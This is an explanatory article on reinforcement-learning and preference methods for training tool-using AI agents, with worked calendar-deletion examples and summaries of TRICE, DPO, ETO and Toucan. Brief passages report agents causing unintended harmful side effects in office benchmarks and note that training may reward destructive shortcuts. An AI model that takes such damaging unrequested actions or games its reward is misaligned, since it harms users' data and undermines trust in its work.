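# Training tool-using AI agents when feedback arrives only after the action has been executed

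## Why a tool call can be judged only after it has run

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out instructions in the model's text and returns the results, which the model uses to write its next step. These instructions are *tool calls*, structured requests that give a tool's name and its arguments, for instance to search the web, write to a database or run a shell command. Many agents improve through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scorer can judge a text answer before anyone acts on it, but often can't judge a tool call until it has run.

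The model being trained is the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. In Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model, that probability depends on the task and on every earlier action and tool response. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the user's request, the starting state of the environment, each action and its response, and the final state. A *rollout* is one attempt that the policy carries out to produce training data, and the *reward* is the numerical score for its outcome. The main reward in *SENTINEL* is 1 if the database ends up as the request required and the reply gives the user the necessary information, and 0 otherwise.

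### Reading a call and running it

Suppose a user asks an office assistant to remove duplicate entries from a calendar. The assistant searches for "budget review", and the search tool returns only the titles and times of three entries: 118 and 204, both on Tuesday at ten, and 131 on Thursday. Entry 118 is the real Tuesday meeting, with twelve guests and the notes. Entry 204 is an empty copy that a phone made while syncing. Entry 131 is a separate meeting with the same title. A developer samples eight candidate calls from the policy: two delete 204, three delete 118, two delete 131, and one tries to delete 240, which does not exist. Wang and colleagues count picking the wrong item among the common errors of tool-using agents.

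If a user wants only advice on tidying a calendar, a rater can rank eight written answers and discard seven without changing the calendar. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes text, which leaves the outside world unchanged, from tool actions, which either fetch information from it or modify it. Much of the training of the reasoning model R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) relied on being able to score text without affecting the outside world. A program checked answers to maths problems against known solutions, and reward models (models trained to predict a preference or a safety label) scored written replies to general questions.

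Ratings of text can be wrong when they are collected early. *RLHS* (2025) studies chatbots that advise people on decisions and observes that users rate the advice before they know how the decision turned out, which gives the chatbot an incentive to raise their hopes. But collecting an early rating of text doesn't require running an action that could, for example, delete someone's meeting.

Developers can also rate calls by reading them, up to a point. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) compares the tool name and arguments of each predicted call with those of a reference call, without running anything. This works if somebody already knows the right call. For the calendar, somebody would have had to open both Tuesday entries in advance and write down 204. Scoring the name and arguments separately is also somewhat misleading here, because a call to delete 118 has the right tool and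 only one wrong number, yet does the most damage of the eight. *ToolRM* (2025) trains reward models to judge tool calls without a reference answer, but leaves adding the state of the tools and their environment to future work. Without the calendar, a judge has little basis for choosing between 118 and 204.

The assistant could open entry 118 before deleting it. That call returns the guest list and changes nothing, and a good agent makes it. But it also has to run, and some consequences of deleting an entry don't appear in any field the assistant can read, such as whether the service emails all the guests.

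### Only the chosen call gets a result

Running a tool call reveals the outcome of that call only. If the assistant deletes 131, the user learns that 131 was a mistake, but not what deleting 118 would have done. Researchers call this *bandit feedback*, after a gambler at a row of slot machines who sees a payout only from the machine he plays. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, describe it for search engines and advertising systems, whose logs record what the system showed and how the user responded, but nothing about what it might have shown instead. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, the data include the correct answer, so a developer can score any prediction.

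Swaminathan and Joachims find that such logs are biased, because they over-represent the choices the old system favoured, and incomplete, because they contain no feedback on the choices it didn't make. The direct remedy is to try the alternatives, which for the calendar means running all eight calls.

If those runs shared one calendar, their order would matter. Suppose the first run deletes 204, which leaves the calendar correct. If the next run deletes 118, Tuesday's meeting disappears altogether. If it deletes 204 again, it gets an error, even though the same call succeeded in the first run. To compare the calls fairly, the developer has to start each one from the same calendar, which requires either eight copies or a way to restore the original.

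That requirement shapes most of the infrastructure in this field. *BIRD-RL* (2026), which trains agents on database work, gives every trajectory its own copy of the database and resets any altered copy before a new attempt uses it. Copying a whole desktop takes much more memory. In *BunshinRL* (2026), Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues allow 4 GB for each workspace, which comes to a terabyte for 256 simultaneous rollouts. Developers can't always rebuild a state by repeating the calls that led to it, because timing, background activity or a remote server's response may differ the second time. Restoring a workspace also doesn't undo effects outside it, as Huang and colleagues point out. For related reasons, *WorkBench* (2024), a test of office agents by Styles, Miller and colleagues, uses five local databases instead of real services such as Gmail, which need logins and whose contents change.

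### From eight results to one update

Suppose the developer now has eight runs from identical calendars, and a verifier (a program that decides whether an attempt succeeded) has compared each final calendar with the correct one. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The update that turns them into learning is a *policy gradient*. In its simplest form, for a group of $G$ runs $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_G$ at the same task $x$,

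$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i \mid x), \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}.$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta(\tau_i \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to what it wrote in run $i$, excluding the tool's output. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i \mid x)$ is the direction to move the weights to make that run more likely. The *advantage* $A_i$ sets the sign and size of the move. It is the run's reward $r_i$ minus the group's mean reward $\bar r$, all divided by the standard deviation $s$ of the group's rewards.

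The mean of the eight rewards is 0.25. Two runs lie 0.75 above it and six lie 0.25 below, so the variance is $(2 \times 0.5625 + 6 \times 0.0625)/8 = 0.1875$ and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Dividing each run's deviation by the standard deviation gives $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$ for each success and $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$ for each failure.

| Call | Runs | Result | Reward | Advantage |
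|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 204 | 2 | Copy gone, meeting intact | 1 | 1.73 |
| Delete 118 | 3 | Meeting gone, empty copy left | 0 | −0.58 |
| Delete 131 | 2 | Thursday's meeting gone, duplicate still there | 0 | −0.58 |
| Delete 240 | 1 | Error, nothing changed | 0 | −0.58 |

(This divides by the full group size when computing the variance, as the formula in *COLLATOR* (2026), a paper on training a coordinator of several agents, also does. Some software divides by seven instead, which gives 1.62 and −0.54.)

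The group mean works as a baseline. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, instead trains a second network to predict the expected reward. Verma (2026) explains in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that a group can replace this network because all the attempts face the same request, so its difficulty cancels out. DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a full version of this idea that also limits how far a single update can move the policy.

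In the table, the harmless error and the loss of a twelve-person meeting both get −0.58 because the reward records only success. Unless the developer includes the damage in the reward, training discourages both equally. In a longer trajectory, if the assistant makes ten sensible searches and then deletes the wrong entry, this method penalizes all eleven steps alike. Working out which step caused the failure is called *credit assignment*, and Zhang and colleagues regard it as largely unsolved for long chains of tool calls.

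A group of eight calls can also provide nothing to learn from, because if all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean. One response, which *State2State* (2026) adopts, is to keep sampling groups until enough of them contain mixed results, up to a fixed limit. This takes more computing time for text, and for an agent it also means executing more calls, many of them on tasks that the policy nearly always fails.

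Developers disagree about dividing by the standard deviation, and Cursor leaves it out. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the division gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Suppose seven correct runs earn 1.00 and an eighth, also correct but a little slow, earns 0.99. With the division, the slow run gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had deleted the wrong meeting while the other seven succeeded. Without the division, it gets about −0.01 for being slow and −0.88 for deleting the wrong meeting. Where rewards mix correctness with small penalties for length or style, leaving out the division looks safer.

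### What execution costs

Every row of that table needed at least one executed call, and execution has three separate costs.

A *side effect* is an unrequested change, such as the loss of Thursday's meeting. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) measured how often agents cause harmful ones. Its test office has a calendar of 300 events, an inbox, customer records and two other databases, and each of the 690 tasks is graded by the final state of them all. GPT-4 did unintended harm in 26% of tasks in 2024. By June 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, did so in 1.9%. The two figures come from different versions of the test, and Styles and Miller warn that newer models may have seen the published tasks during training, but these differences probably don't explain all of such a large drop.

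Training rarely begins with a model that good. Among the models in the same test that anyone can download and train further, the rate ranged from 6.8% for Kimi-K2.6 to 44.3% for Mistral Small 4. Styles and Miller set the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, to zero where they could. DeepSeek set it to 1 when producing rollouts for R1's first stage, because training needs varied attempts. An agent in training is therefore likely to err more often than the same agent in a test. Some of the remaining errors are simple oversights, such as treating five calendar events as the whole list when the documentation mentions that several of WorkBench's search tools return at most five results.

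The time and money spent on tool calls add up even if every call is harmless. A call in a desktop environment takes seconds to minutes, according to Huang and colleagues, and when all rollouts must finish before the next update, a few slow ones hold up the rest. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 512 outputs each, or 5.3 million outputs. Those outputs were written answers, but if each had included one call to a service that charges a cent per call, the calls alone would have cost about $53,000.

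*Irreversibility* is a separate problem. The user can probably restore entry 118 from a deleted-items folder, but if deleting it sent a cancellation to twelve guests, the message can't be taken back once they have read it. Payments and unrecoverable deletions can't be undone either. Money can buy more attempts and a reset can repair a copied calendar, but the only protection against these calls is to stop them before they run.

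### Rare errors at training scale

An assistant that makes a destructive mistake once in 10,000 calls would seem very reliable to its owner. At ten calls a day, the owner would wait nearly three years on average for the first one. A training run of 100,000 calls gives

$$100{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 10$$

expected destructive mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting through with none is about $e^{-10}$, or one in 22,000. In practice they cluster, because eight attempts at one confusing calendar tend to go wrong together. Clustering makes a clean run likelier and a bad one worse, and leaves the expected number at ten.

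The rate will also shift as the policy changes. Training may lower it if the reward penalises the mistake, or raise it if a destructive shortcut scores well. Testing beforehand gives only limited assurance. By a statistical rule of thumb, $n$ independent trials without a failure put the failure rate below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. A perfect result on 690 independent tasks would therefore show only that the rate is under roughly 0.4%. Showing that it is under one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 calls without a failure. A developer who wants less than one expected accident in 100,000 calls needs about 300,000, which is more than the training run itself uses.

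### Where the calls run

Developers can choose what a tool call affects. *Live execution* means running it against the real service, data or user. A *sandbox* is an isolated, resettable computer in which real code runs but should not affect anything outside. A *simulated tool* is a program or another model that returns a plausible result in place of the real tool. A simulated calendar sends no cancellations, but the quality of training then depends on how accurately it imitates the real service. If the real calendar emails guests and the simulated one does not, the policy is never trained on the effects of those emails.

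They can also choose when calls run. In *online training*, the policy keeps producing new rollouts as it learns, while in *offline training* it learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and executes no further calls. This choice is separate from whether the calls act on real systems. An assistant can train online for weeks on copied calendars, and an offline log may consist entirely of calls that ran on real ones.

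Offline training causes no new accidents, but its data covers only the actions the logged system tried. Swaminathan and Joachims note that if that system never tried some of the options, learning can fall short of the best choice however long the log grows. For example, if the old assistant always deleted the lower-numbered of two duplicates, even a log of a million deletions would contain no case in which it deleted number 204 and kept number 118.

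## TRICE: ranking candidate responses by their results

A developer can fill the gaps in such a log by collecting several responses to the same request, checking the result of each, and training the model to prefer the better ones. *Making Language Models Better Tool Learners with Execution Feedback* (Qiao, Gui and colleagues, May 2023) applied this approach to tool calls. Its method, TRICE (from "tool learning with execution feedback"), addresses a fairly narrow problem. Models fine-tuned on examples of tool use tend to call a tool even when they could answer correctly without one, and each needless call is another chance to send a wrong argument or misread the result.

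Qiao and colleagues gave each of four kinds of question one tool: a calculator for maths word problems, a Wikipedia search for general knowledge, a question-answering model for incomplete statements of fact, and a translator for foreign-language questions about an English passage. The model being trained writes either an answer or a single tool call.

### Labels from the model's own mistakes

TRICE begins by testing the untrained model on the training questions. The target output is the correct answer if the model gets a question right, and a tool call if it gets it wrong. ChatGPT generated these calls from each question and its correct answer. For a question about how many five-cent pencils Mrs Hilt can buy with 50 cents, the call is `calculator(50/5)`. The labels are specific to one model, since a weaker model needs the calculator more often. They are also a little noisy, because a lucky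 guess marks a question as needing no tool.

The next stage is *behaviour cloning*, supervised fine-tuning that trains the model to reproduce these targets token by token. This teaches the model how to write a tool call. On most tasks it also left the model too dependent on tools, which Qiao and colleagues attribute to an uneven mix of examples with and without tools.

TRICE then collects five candidate responses to each question. One is the target from the first step, which serves as the reference. ChatGPT and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, supply one each and must use a tool. Two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Alpaca-7B, supply the other two after a brief round of the same fine-tuning, and can answer with or without a tool.

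The reference always ranks first. The other candidates are ranked first by whether they lead to the correct answer, then by whether they match the reference in using a tool or not. If the reference for the pencil question is the calculator call, another calculator call that returns 10 ranks second, and a candidate that writes 10 unaided ranks third. A call to `calculator(50*5)` ranks fourth, and an unaided guess of 45 ranks last. Third place seems too low for a candidate that is correct and needs no tool call. It ranks below the second candidate only because it doesn't match the tool-use label, which records what the model could do before training.

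### The ranking loss

A *ranking loss* penalises the model for giving a worse candidate a higher probability than a better one. To compute it, Qiao and colleagues first give each candidate $y_i$ a score, the average log probability of its tokens under the model:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{m}\log \pi_\theta(y_{i,m}\mid q,\,y_{i,<m}).$$

Here $q$ is the question, $y_{i,m}$ is the candidate's $m$-th token, $y_{i,<m}$ is the tokens before it, and $|y_i|$ is the candidate's length. Without dividing by length, short responses would nearly always score higher. For example, a ten-token call whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a total log probability of −6.9, while a three-token answer at 0.3 per token has −3.6. Averaged over tokens, the call scores −0.69 and the answer −1.20, so the call ranks higher.

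If $r_i$ is the candidate's place in the quality order, with higher meaning better, the loss adds up a penalty for every pair in which the worse candidate has the higher score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i<r_j}\max(0,\;p_i-p_j).$$

Suppose the model gives three candidates, listed from best to worst, scores of −1.2, −0.9 and −0.7, which ranks them in reverse order. The middle candidate scores 0.3 higher than the best, the worst scores 0.5 higher than the best, and the worst scores 0.2 higher than the middle, so the loss is 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.0. Training raises the best candidate's score because it is too low in two pairs, and lowers the worst candidate's score because it is too high in two pairs. The middle candidate's score is too high in one pair and too low in the other, so the two effects on it cancel.

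The ranking loss is zero once the candidates' scores are in the right order, even if the scores are as close as −0.80, −0.81 and −0.82. It also ignores how much worse one result is than another. Still, a ranking can separate outcomes that a success-or-failure reward treats as the same. In the calendar example, a developer could rank the harmless error above losing the twelve-person meeting, but couldn't express that losing the meeting is far more serious.

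The model can also satisfy this loss by making bad candidates less likely without making good ones more likely, and its calls may lose their proper format along the way. Qiao and colleagues therefore keep the supervised loss on the reference output and add the ranking loss with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sft}}.$$

They tried weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. At 0.1, the badly ordered example above would add only 0.1 to the total.

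The ranking stage follows *RRHF* (2023), a method for aligning text responses with human feedback. Qiao and colleagues call this stage reinforcement learning, but it is offline because they gather all the candidates before training starts.

### What TRICE achieved

The table gives average scores over eight sets of questions, two of which cover a single task each. The "few examples" column gives scores for models with three worked examples in the prompt and no further training.

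| Base model | Few examples | Fine-tuned, never uses tools | Fine-tuned, always uses tools | TRICE, one task at a time | TRICE, all tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | 18.7 | 23.9 | 29.8 | 32.7 | 36.8 |
| Alpaca-7B | 26.2 | 30.4 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 45.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | 30.5 | 33.4 | 38.7 | 42.4 | 46.9 |

For Vicuna-7B, the best TRICE model averages 46.9, compared with 33.4 for fine-tuning without tools and 38.7 for fine-tuning that always uses them. It also beats GPT-3.5, a much larger model, which averages 42.8 without tools. Training on all the tasks together instead of one at a time accounts for 4.5 of the points gained, and not all of the rest comes from ranking. Qiao and colleagues report that behaviour cloning alone improves results substantially, that ranking adds to this improvement, and that ranking without cloning first works poorly.

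Results on individual tasks show why deciding whether to call a tool matters. On ASDiv, a set of maths word problems, Vicuna scores 52.3 if it never uses the calculator, 69.4 if it always does, and 81.2 with TRICE. On the incomplete statements of fact, always calling the question-answering model lowers the score from 52.9 to 45.7, while with TRICE it is 55.4.

According to the paper's appendix, the models usually performed best within the first 10 to 40 steps of the ranking stage, and longer training made them much worse even though the loss kept falling. The loss only measures how the model orders a few fixed strings, so it can fall while the model gets worse at writing its own responses.

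Most of those strings came from other models. One of the five candidates used to train Vicuna came from a version of Vicuna, and none of those used to train ChatGLM came from ChatGLM. A developer can collect other models' responses once and reuse them, and a stronger model can supply good calls that the policy would rarely find. But these responses may not include the policy's own habitual mistakes. If the policy often deletes entry 118 and none of the other models do, ranking their calls won't correct that mistake.

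TRICE also avoided the harder problem of executing actions that change something. Its four tools only look something up or compute something, so a bad call did no more than return a useless result, and Qiao and colleagues could run every candidate without copying or resetting anything. They suggest using the method mainly in virtual environments because trial and error in the real world takes too long, not because it might do damage.

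### Direct preference optimisation

Many later methods for ranking tool calls replace TRICE's loss with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), published in the same month as TRICE, introduced the method for pairs of texts in which a person prefers one to the other. For tool calls, the result of execution can replace the person's judgement.

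The derivation starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from preferences, which is to maximise reward while staying close to a frozen copy of the model called the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the goal penalises moving away. The best policy for this goal has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

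It takes the reference model's probability for response $y$ to request $x$ and raises it exponentially with the reward $r(x,y)$. Turning this proportion into an equation means dividing by a constant, $Z(x)$, that makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing that constant would mean summing over every possible response. Write $\rho^*(y)$ for the best policy's probability of $y$ divided by the reference model's. Solving for the reward then gives

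$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\rho^*(y)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Rafailov and colleagues then use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same request, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)}\right),$$

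averaged over all pairs, where $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the same ratio for the model in training, $y_w$ is the better response, $y_l$ is the worse one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. So there's no need for a separate reward model or for fresh rollouts during training. Unlike TRICE's loss, this one never reaches zero. It keeps widening the gap after the order is right, with less and less force.

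The loss depends only on how large one ratio is compared with the other, so it can fall even when the right action becomes less likely. In the calendar example, suppose the reference model deletes 204 (the right choice) with probability 0.25 and 118 with probability 0.375, and $\beta = 0.1$. Before training, the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If training raises 204 to 0.5 and lowers 118 to 0.15, the probability of 204 relative to 118 grows fivefold, and the loss drops to about 0.62. Halving 204 to 0.125 and cutting 118 to a tenth, 0.0375, produces the same fivefold increase and the same loss, but the assistant now makes the right call half as often as before training and gives 84% of its probability to other actions, such as deleting Thursday's meeting.

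Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, found this pattern in practice. Tang trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 161 pairs from its own attempts at simulated customer-service tasks. Each pair comes from the point where a successful and a failed attempt at the same task diverge. In the best of 16 settings, the average reward rose from 0.338 to 0.355, and the correct actions became slightly more likely than under the reference model. A harsher setting produced a much wider gap between correct and incorrect actions (5.05 against 2.83) and told them apart slightly more accurately (94% against 93%), but it made the correct actions less likely and ruined performance on the airline and retail tasks. A developer who looked only at the gap or the accuracy would have picked the wrong model. The gain in the best setting is small,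 and Tang tested on the same tasks that supplied the pairs.

### Pairing whole trajectories

TRICE ranks single calls, but an agent often fails over a long sequence of them. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) applies DPO to complete trajectories. Its method, ETO (exploration-based trajectory optimisation), fine-tunes a model on expert trajectories, then has the resulting agent attempt each training task once. If the agent's reward differs from the expert's, the two trajectories form a pair, usually with the expert's as the better one. If both succeed, ETO discards the pair. It then trains the agent on the remaining pairs with DPO, calculating the probability of a trajectory as the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and leaving out the text that the environment returned. The improved agent can attempt the tasks again to collect new failures.

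The experiments used a simulated web shop, a text-based science laboratory and a simulated household, so an agent could "buy" the wrong item without spending real money. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model, ETO raised the average reward from 63.1 to 67.4 in the shop and from 53.0 to 65.0 on unfamiliar variants of the science tasks. Adding the agent's successful runs to the fine-tuning data, which is filtering without ranking, reached only 63.6 in the shop and 54.3 on the science variants. Proximal Policy Optimization reached 64.2 in the shop but fell to 29.1 on unfamiliar household tasks, where fine-tuning alone had scored 67.2 and ETO scored 72.4. So the failures contained useful information that the successes lacked, at least for a model that had already learnt from an expert.

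The results are much worse without the expert. In one experiment, Song and colleagues took the untuned model, which scored 17.9 in the shop, and paired its own better and worse attempts. ETO alone lowered the score to 12.5. Fine-tuning the model on its successful attempts first raised the score to 48.4, and ETO then raised it to 51.2. A plausible reason for the drop with ETO alone is that the better of two attempts by a weak agent is often still poor, and DPO rewards the model for preferring it without requiring that it be good.

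Repeating the training didn't help for long either. Performance on the shop and laboratory tasks rose for two rounds and began to decline from the third, and on the household tasks only the first round helped. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since every round uses the same tasks and the same expert trajectories.

Comparing whole trajectories also leaves credit assignment unsolved, because the loss lowers the probability of the entire failed run, including its sensible steps. Song and colleagues tried comparing pairs of single steps instead, using the final reward to judge each step. With the same settings as before, the shop score fell to 8.3. Gentler training brought it to 62.8, just below its starting value. They suspect that the final reward estimated each action's quality too inaccurately.

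Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, use extra execution to make single-step comparisons work. They stop a run at a decision, save the state of the environment, and sample alternative actions from the model. They restore the saved state before trying each action, then let the model continue to the end of the task, and a verifier checks the result. If one action leads to success and another to failure, the two form a pair.

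They collected 1,150 such pairs in synthetic environments and used them to train a 30-billion-parameter model already trained on 30,395 successful demonstrations. The pairs added 3.1, 2.2 and 3.4 points on three tests of multi-step tool use. The demonstrations had contributed far more, raising the score on the first test from 52.4 to 85.1. The pair labels can also be wrong, because the same model finishes every attempt. If it makes a good choice but gets a later step wrong, the good choice can be labelled as the rejected half of a pair.

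In *TOUMAII*, Pötzsch and Rossgoderer (2026) built about 4.5 million preference pairs from an existing collection of tool-use conversations, nearly 4,000 times as many pairs as Yuan and colleagues used. The pairs include mistakes that models had actually generated. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on this data performed about as well as it did with other high-quality preference datasets for tool calls. The two studies' models and tests are too different for a direct comparison, but more pairs don't seem to bring an obvious advantage.

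### Showing the model its failed call

All these methods change the model's weights. A simpler approach, which most agents already use, is to leave the failed call and its error message in the conversation and let the model try again. This takes almost no extra time or computation when a call merely returns an error, but it can't undo a deletion, and the model starts the next conversation with the same tendencies.

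Showing a small model a failed call and its error message can make the model more likely to write that call again. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, August 2026) tested six models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with twelve tools. It compared how likely a model was to write a particular wrong call before the attempt and after seeing the call and its error message. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the wrong one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Because the correct call shares most of its text with the wrong one, it also became more likely, but by much less.

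To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement of the call. This alone produced 83% of the effect. The models were mostly copying text in their context, and being told that the call had failed made little difference. Longer error messages didn't measurably help, and those that quoted the failed call made repetition slightly more likely.

Gumaan then let a 0.5-billion-parameter model attempt 24 tasks freely. With the usual transcript, 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. Deleting the failed attempt from the transcript raised this to 80%, because the model always chose its most likely next words and so made the same mistake from the same starting point. Blocking the exact text of failed calls cut repeats to 8%, but the model still solved 42% of the tasks. Instructing the model not to repeat failed calls had no clear effect on repetition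 but raised success to 58%, and Gumaan doesn't claim to know why.

These results don't carry over directly to the large models that companies use as agents. Gumaan tested no model above 1.7 billion parameters, and within each family the larger model showed a weaker effect. Except in the 24 free-running tasks, Gumaan also created the wrong calls by altering correct ones rather than using errors the models had made.

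Training can also teach a model to make better use of the results its tools return. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes models on examples in which a stronger model tries out the available tools, sees what they return, and corrects its errors before solving the task. It then trains the models further with GRPO. On a standard test of tool use, this raised the share of tasks a 7-billion-parameter model solved from 43.4% to 66.4%. Fine-tuning on ordinary successful runs reached 53.8%, and the best rival method that used reinforcement learning reached 58.4%. The trained models make more calls per task because they experiment first. That is acceptable with a search tool, but a calendar assistant can't safely test a delete function on a real meeting.

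## Toucan: keeping only the runs that pass a check

Unlike ranking losses, which compare bad attempts with good ones, *rejection sampling* discards the bad ones. The developer samples several attempts at each task, executes them and fine-tunes the model on those that pass a check. The improved model can then make the next batch of attempts. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the method as a standard way to train agents. It probably became standard partly because the training step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

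### Toolformer's early version

A few months before TRICE, *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu et al., 2023) applied this idea to single calls inside ordinary web text. GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, proposed calls to the four kinds of tool used in TRICE and to a calendar that returns the date, and a program ran every call. For example, in the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", the model could insert `Calculator(400 / 1400)` just before "29%", and the tool would return 0.29.

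The check was whether the result made the following text easier to predict. Let $L(z)$ be the model's prediction loss on the next few tokens when $z$ comes before the passage. Schick and colleagues kept a call $c$ with result $r$ if

$$\min\big(L(\varnothing),\,L(c)\big)-L(c,r)\;\ge\;\tau.$$

Here $L(\varnothing)$ is the loss with no call, $L(c)$ is the loss with the call but not its result, and $\tau$ is a threshold. Using the smaller of the two losses means that a call passes only if its result helps, not merely because its wording contains a hint.

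This check needs no answer key, but for some tools it rejects nearly every call. More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls. It also gives some useless calls high scores. A Wikipedia search for "Fast train success", on a page headed "Catch this fast train to success!", returned an article about a pop single but still lowered the loss by 0.92, while a correct translation on another page lowered it by 0.70. Even so, the fine-tuned model scored 40.4 on the ASDiv maths problems, compared with 7.5 for the original GPT-J and 14.0 for GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger.

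A call that deletes a calendar entry returns little more than a confirmation, which hardly helps a model predict text. For agents that take actions, developers check the result of the task instead.

### Rewards of 0 and 1

Rejection sampling is also a form of reinforcement learning. Give each run a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and use the reward itself in the policy gradient in place of the advantage. If $n$ of $k$ runs at a task pass, then

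$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i\mid x)=\frac nk\left[\frac1n\sum_{i:\,r_i=1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i\mid x)\right].$$

The bracket is the gradient for supervised fine-tuning on the kept runs. The failed runs contribute nothing because their coefficient is zero. In the calendar example, training makes deleting 204 more likely, and deleting 118 becomes less likely only because the probabilities have to add up to one. GRPO directly lowers the probability of the three runs that deleted 118, giving each an advantage of −0.58. Subtracting the mean reward doesn't change the direction of a task's update when averaged over many batches, but it usually makes the update from a single batch less noisy.

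The factor $n/k$ matters when tasks differ in difficulty. A developer who averages over each task's kept runs leaves it out, and *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that this comes close to maximising the logarithm of the success probability instead of the probability itself. If $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the expected update is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^k}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p.$$

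With eight attempts, the multiplier is 5.7 for a task with a 10% success rate and 1.1 for one with a 90% success rate, so hard tasks count for more. If the developer pools all the kept runs instead, each task is again weighted by its success rate, and easy tasks supply most of the data.

The equivalence assumes that the runs come from the current model, so it weakens with repeated passes over old runs. It doesn't hold at all in Toucan, because other models produced the runs and the model in training imitates them.

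### How the Toucan team chose servers and tasks

In *TOUCAN*, Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025) published 1,527,259 trajectories of agents calling real tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that applications use to offer tools to language models. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools through this standard.

The team found about 2,800 servers on GitHub and on Smithery, a public registry. They kept the 871 that an agent could use over the internet without third-party credentials, such as an API key. They then tested the tools with sample questions and dropped servers whose tools returned errors or didn't work. That left 495 servers, about 18% of the original number, with more than 2,000 tools.

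Five open models wrote the tasks. Each task required one to three tools, sometimes from several servers. For another set of tasks, the models could freely combine tools from 25 servers that the team had picked by hand. Kimi-K2, one of the five, then rated every task from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including realism, how easy the answer was to verify, and whether it would stay the same over time. The team removed the weaker tasks.

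### The filters on runs

GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-32B attempted the remaining tasks. Fixed rules removed runs in which the agent failed to start or connect, made no tool call, got a failed response from a tool, or included a local file path. A program also measured what share of the required tools each run used and whether it used them in the expected order. Finally, GPT-OSS-120B rated each run, including its own, for completeness (whether it did everything the user asked) and conciseness (whether it did so without unnecessary steps).

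Xu and colleagues don't report how many runs the fixed rules removed. The ratings evidently didn't filter every poor run out of the published set, because a sample run in the paper's appendix scored 2 out of 5 for completeness and used only one of its three required tools. The team selected strictly later, when choosing data for fine-tuning, and required top marks for the task's quality and realism, at least 4 for completeness and conciseness, and use of every required tool. After rebalancing the categories, they had 119,300 runs, or 7.8% of the published set.

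About a third of these runs contain no tool calls. The team made them by pairing tasks with the wrong servers and keeping only the runs in which the agent called no tools.

### Benchmark gains

The team fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 models on this data. BFCL V3 tests whether a model writes correct function calls, and τ-bench and τ²-bench simulate customer service. Each cell gives the percentage score before and after fine-tuning.

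| Model | BFCL V3 | τ-bench | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1 → 58.3 | 15.0 → 22.5 | 16.1 → 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.7 → 65.1 | 30.9 → 35.2 | 24.5 → 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.7 → 70.5 | 38.8 → 42.3 | 29.4 → 31.6 |

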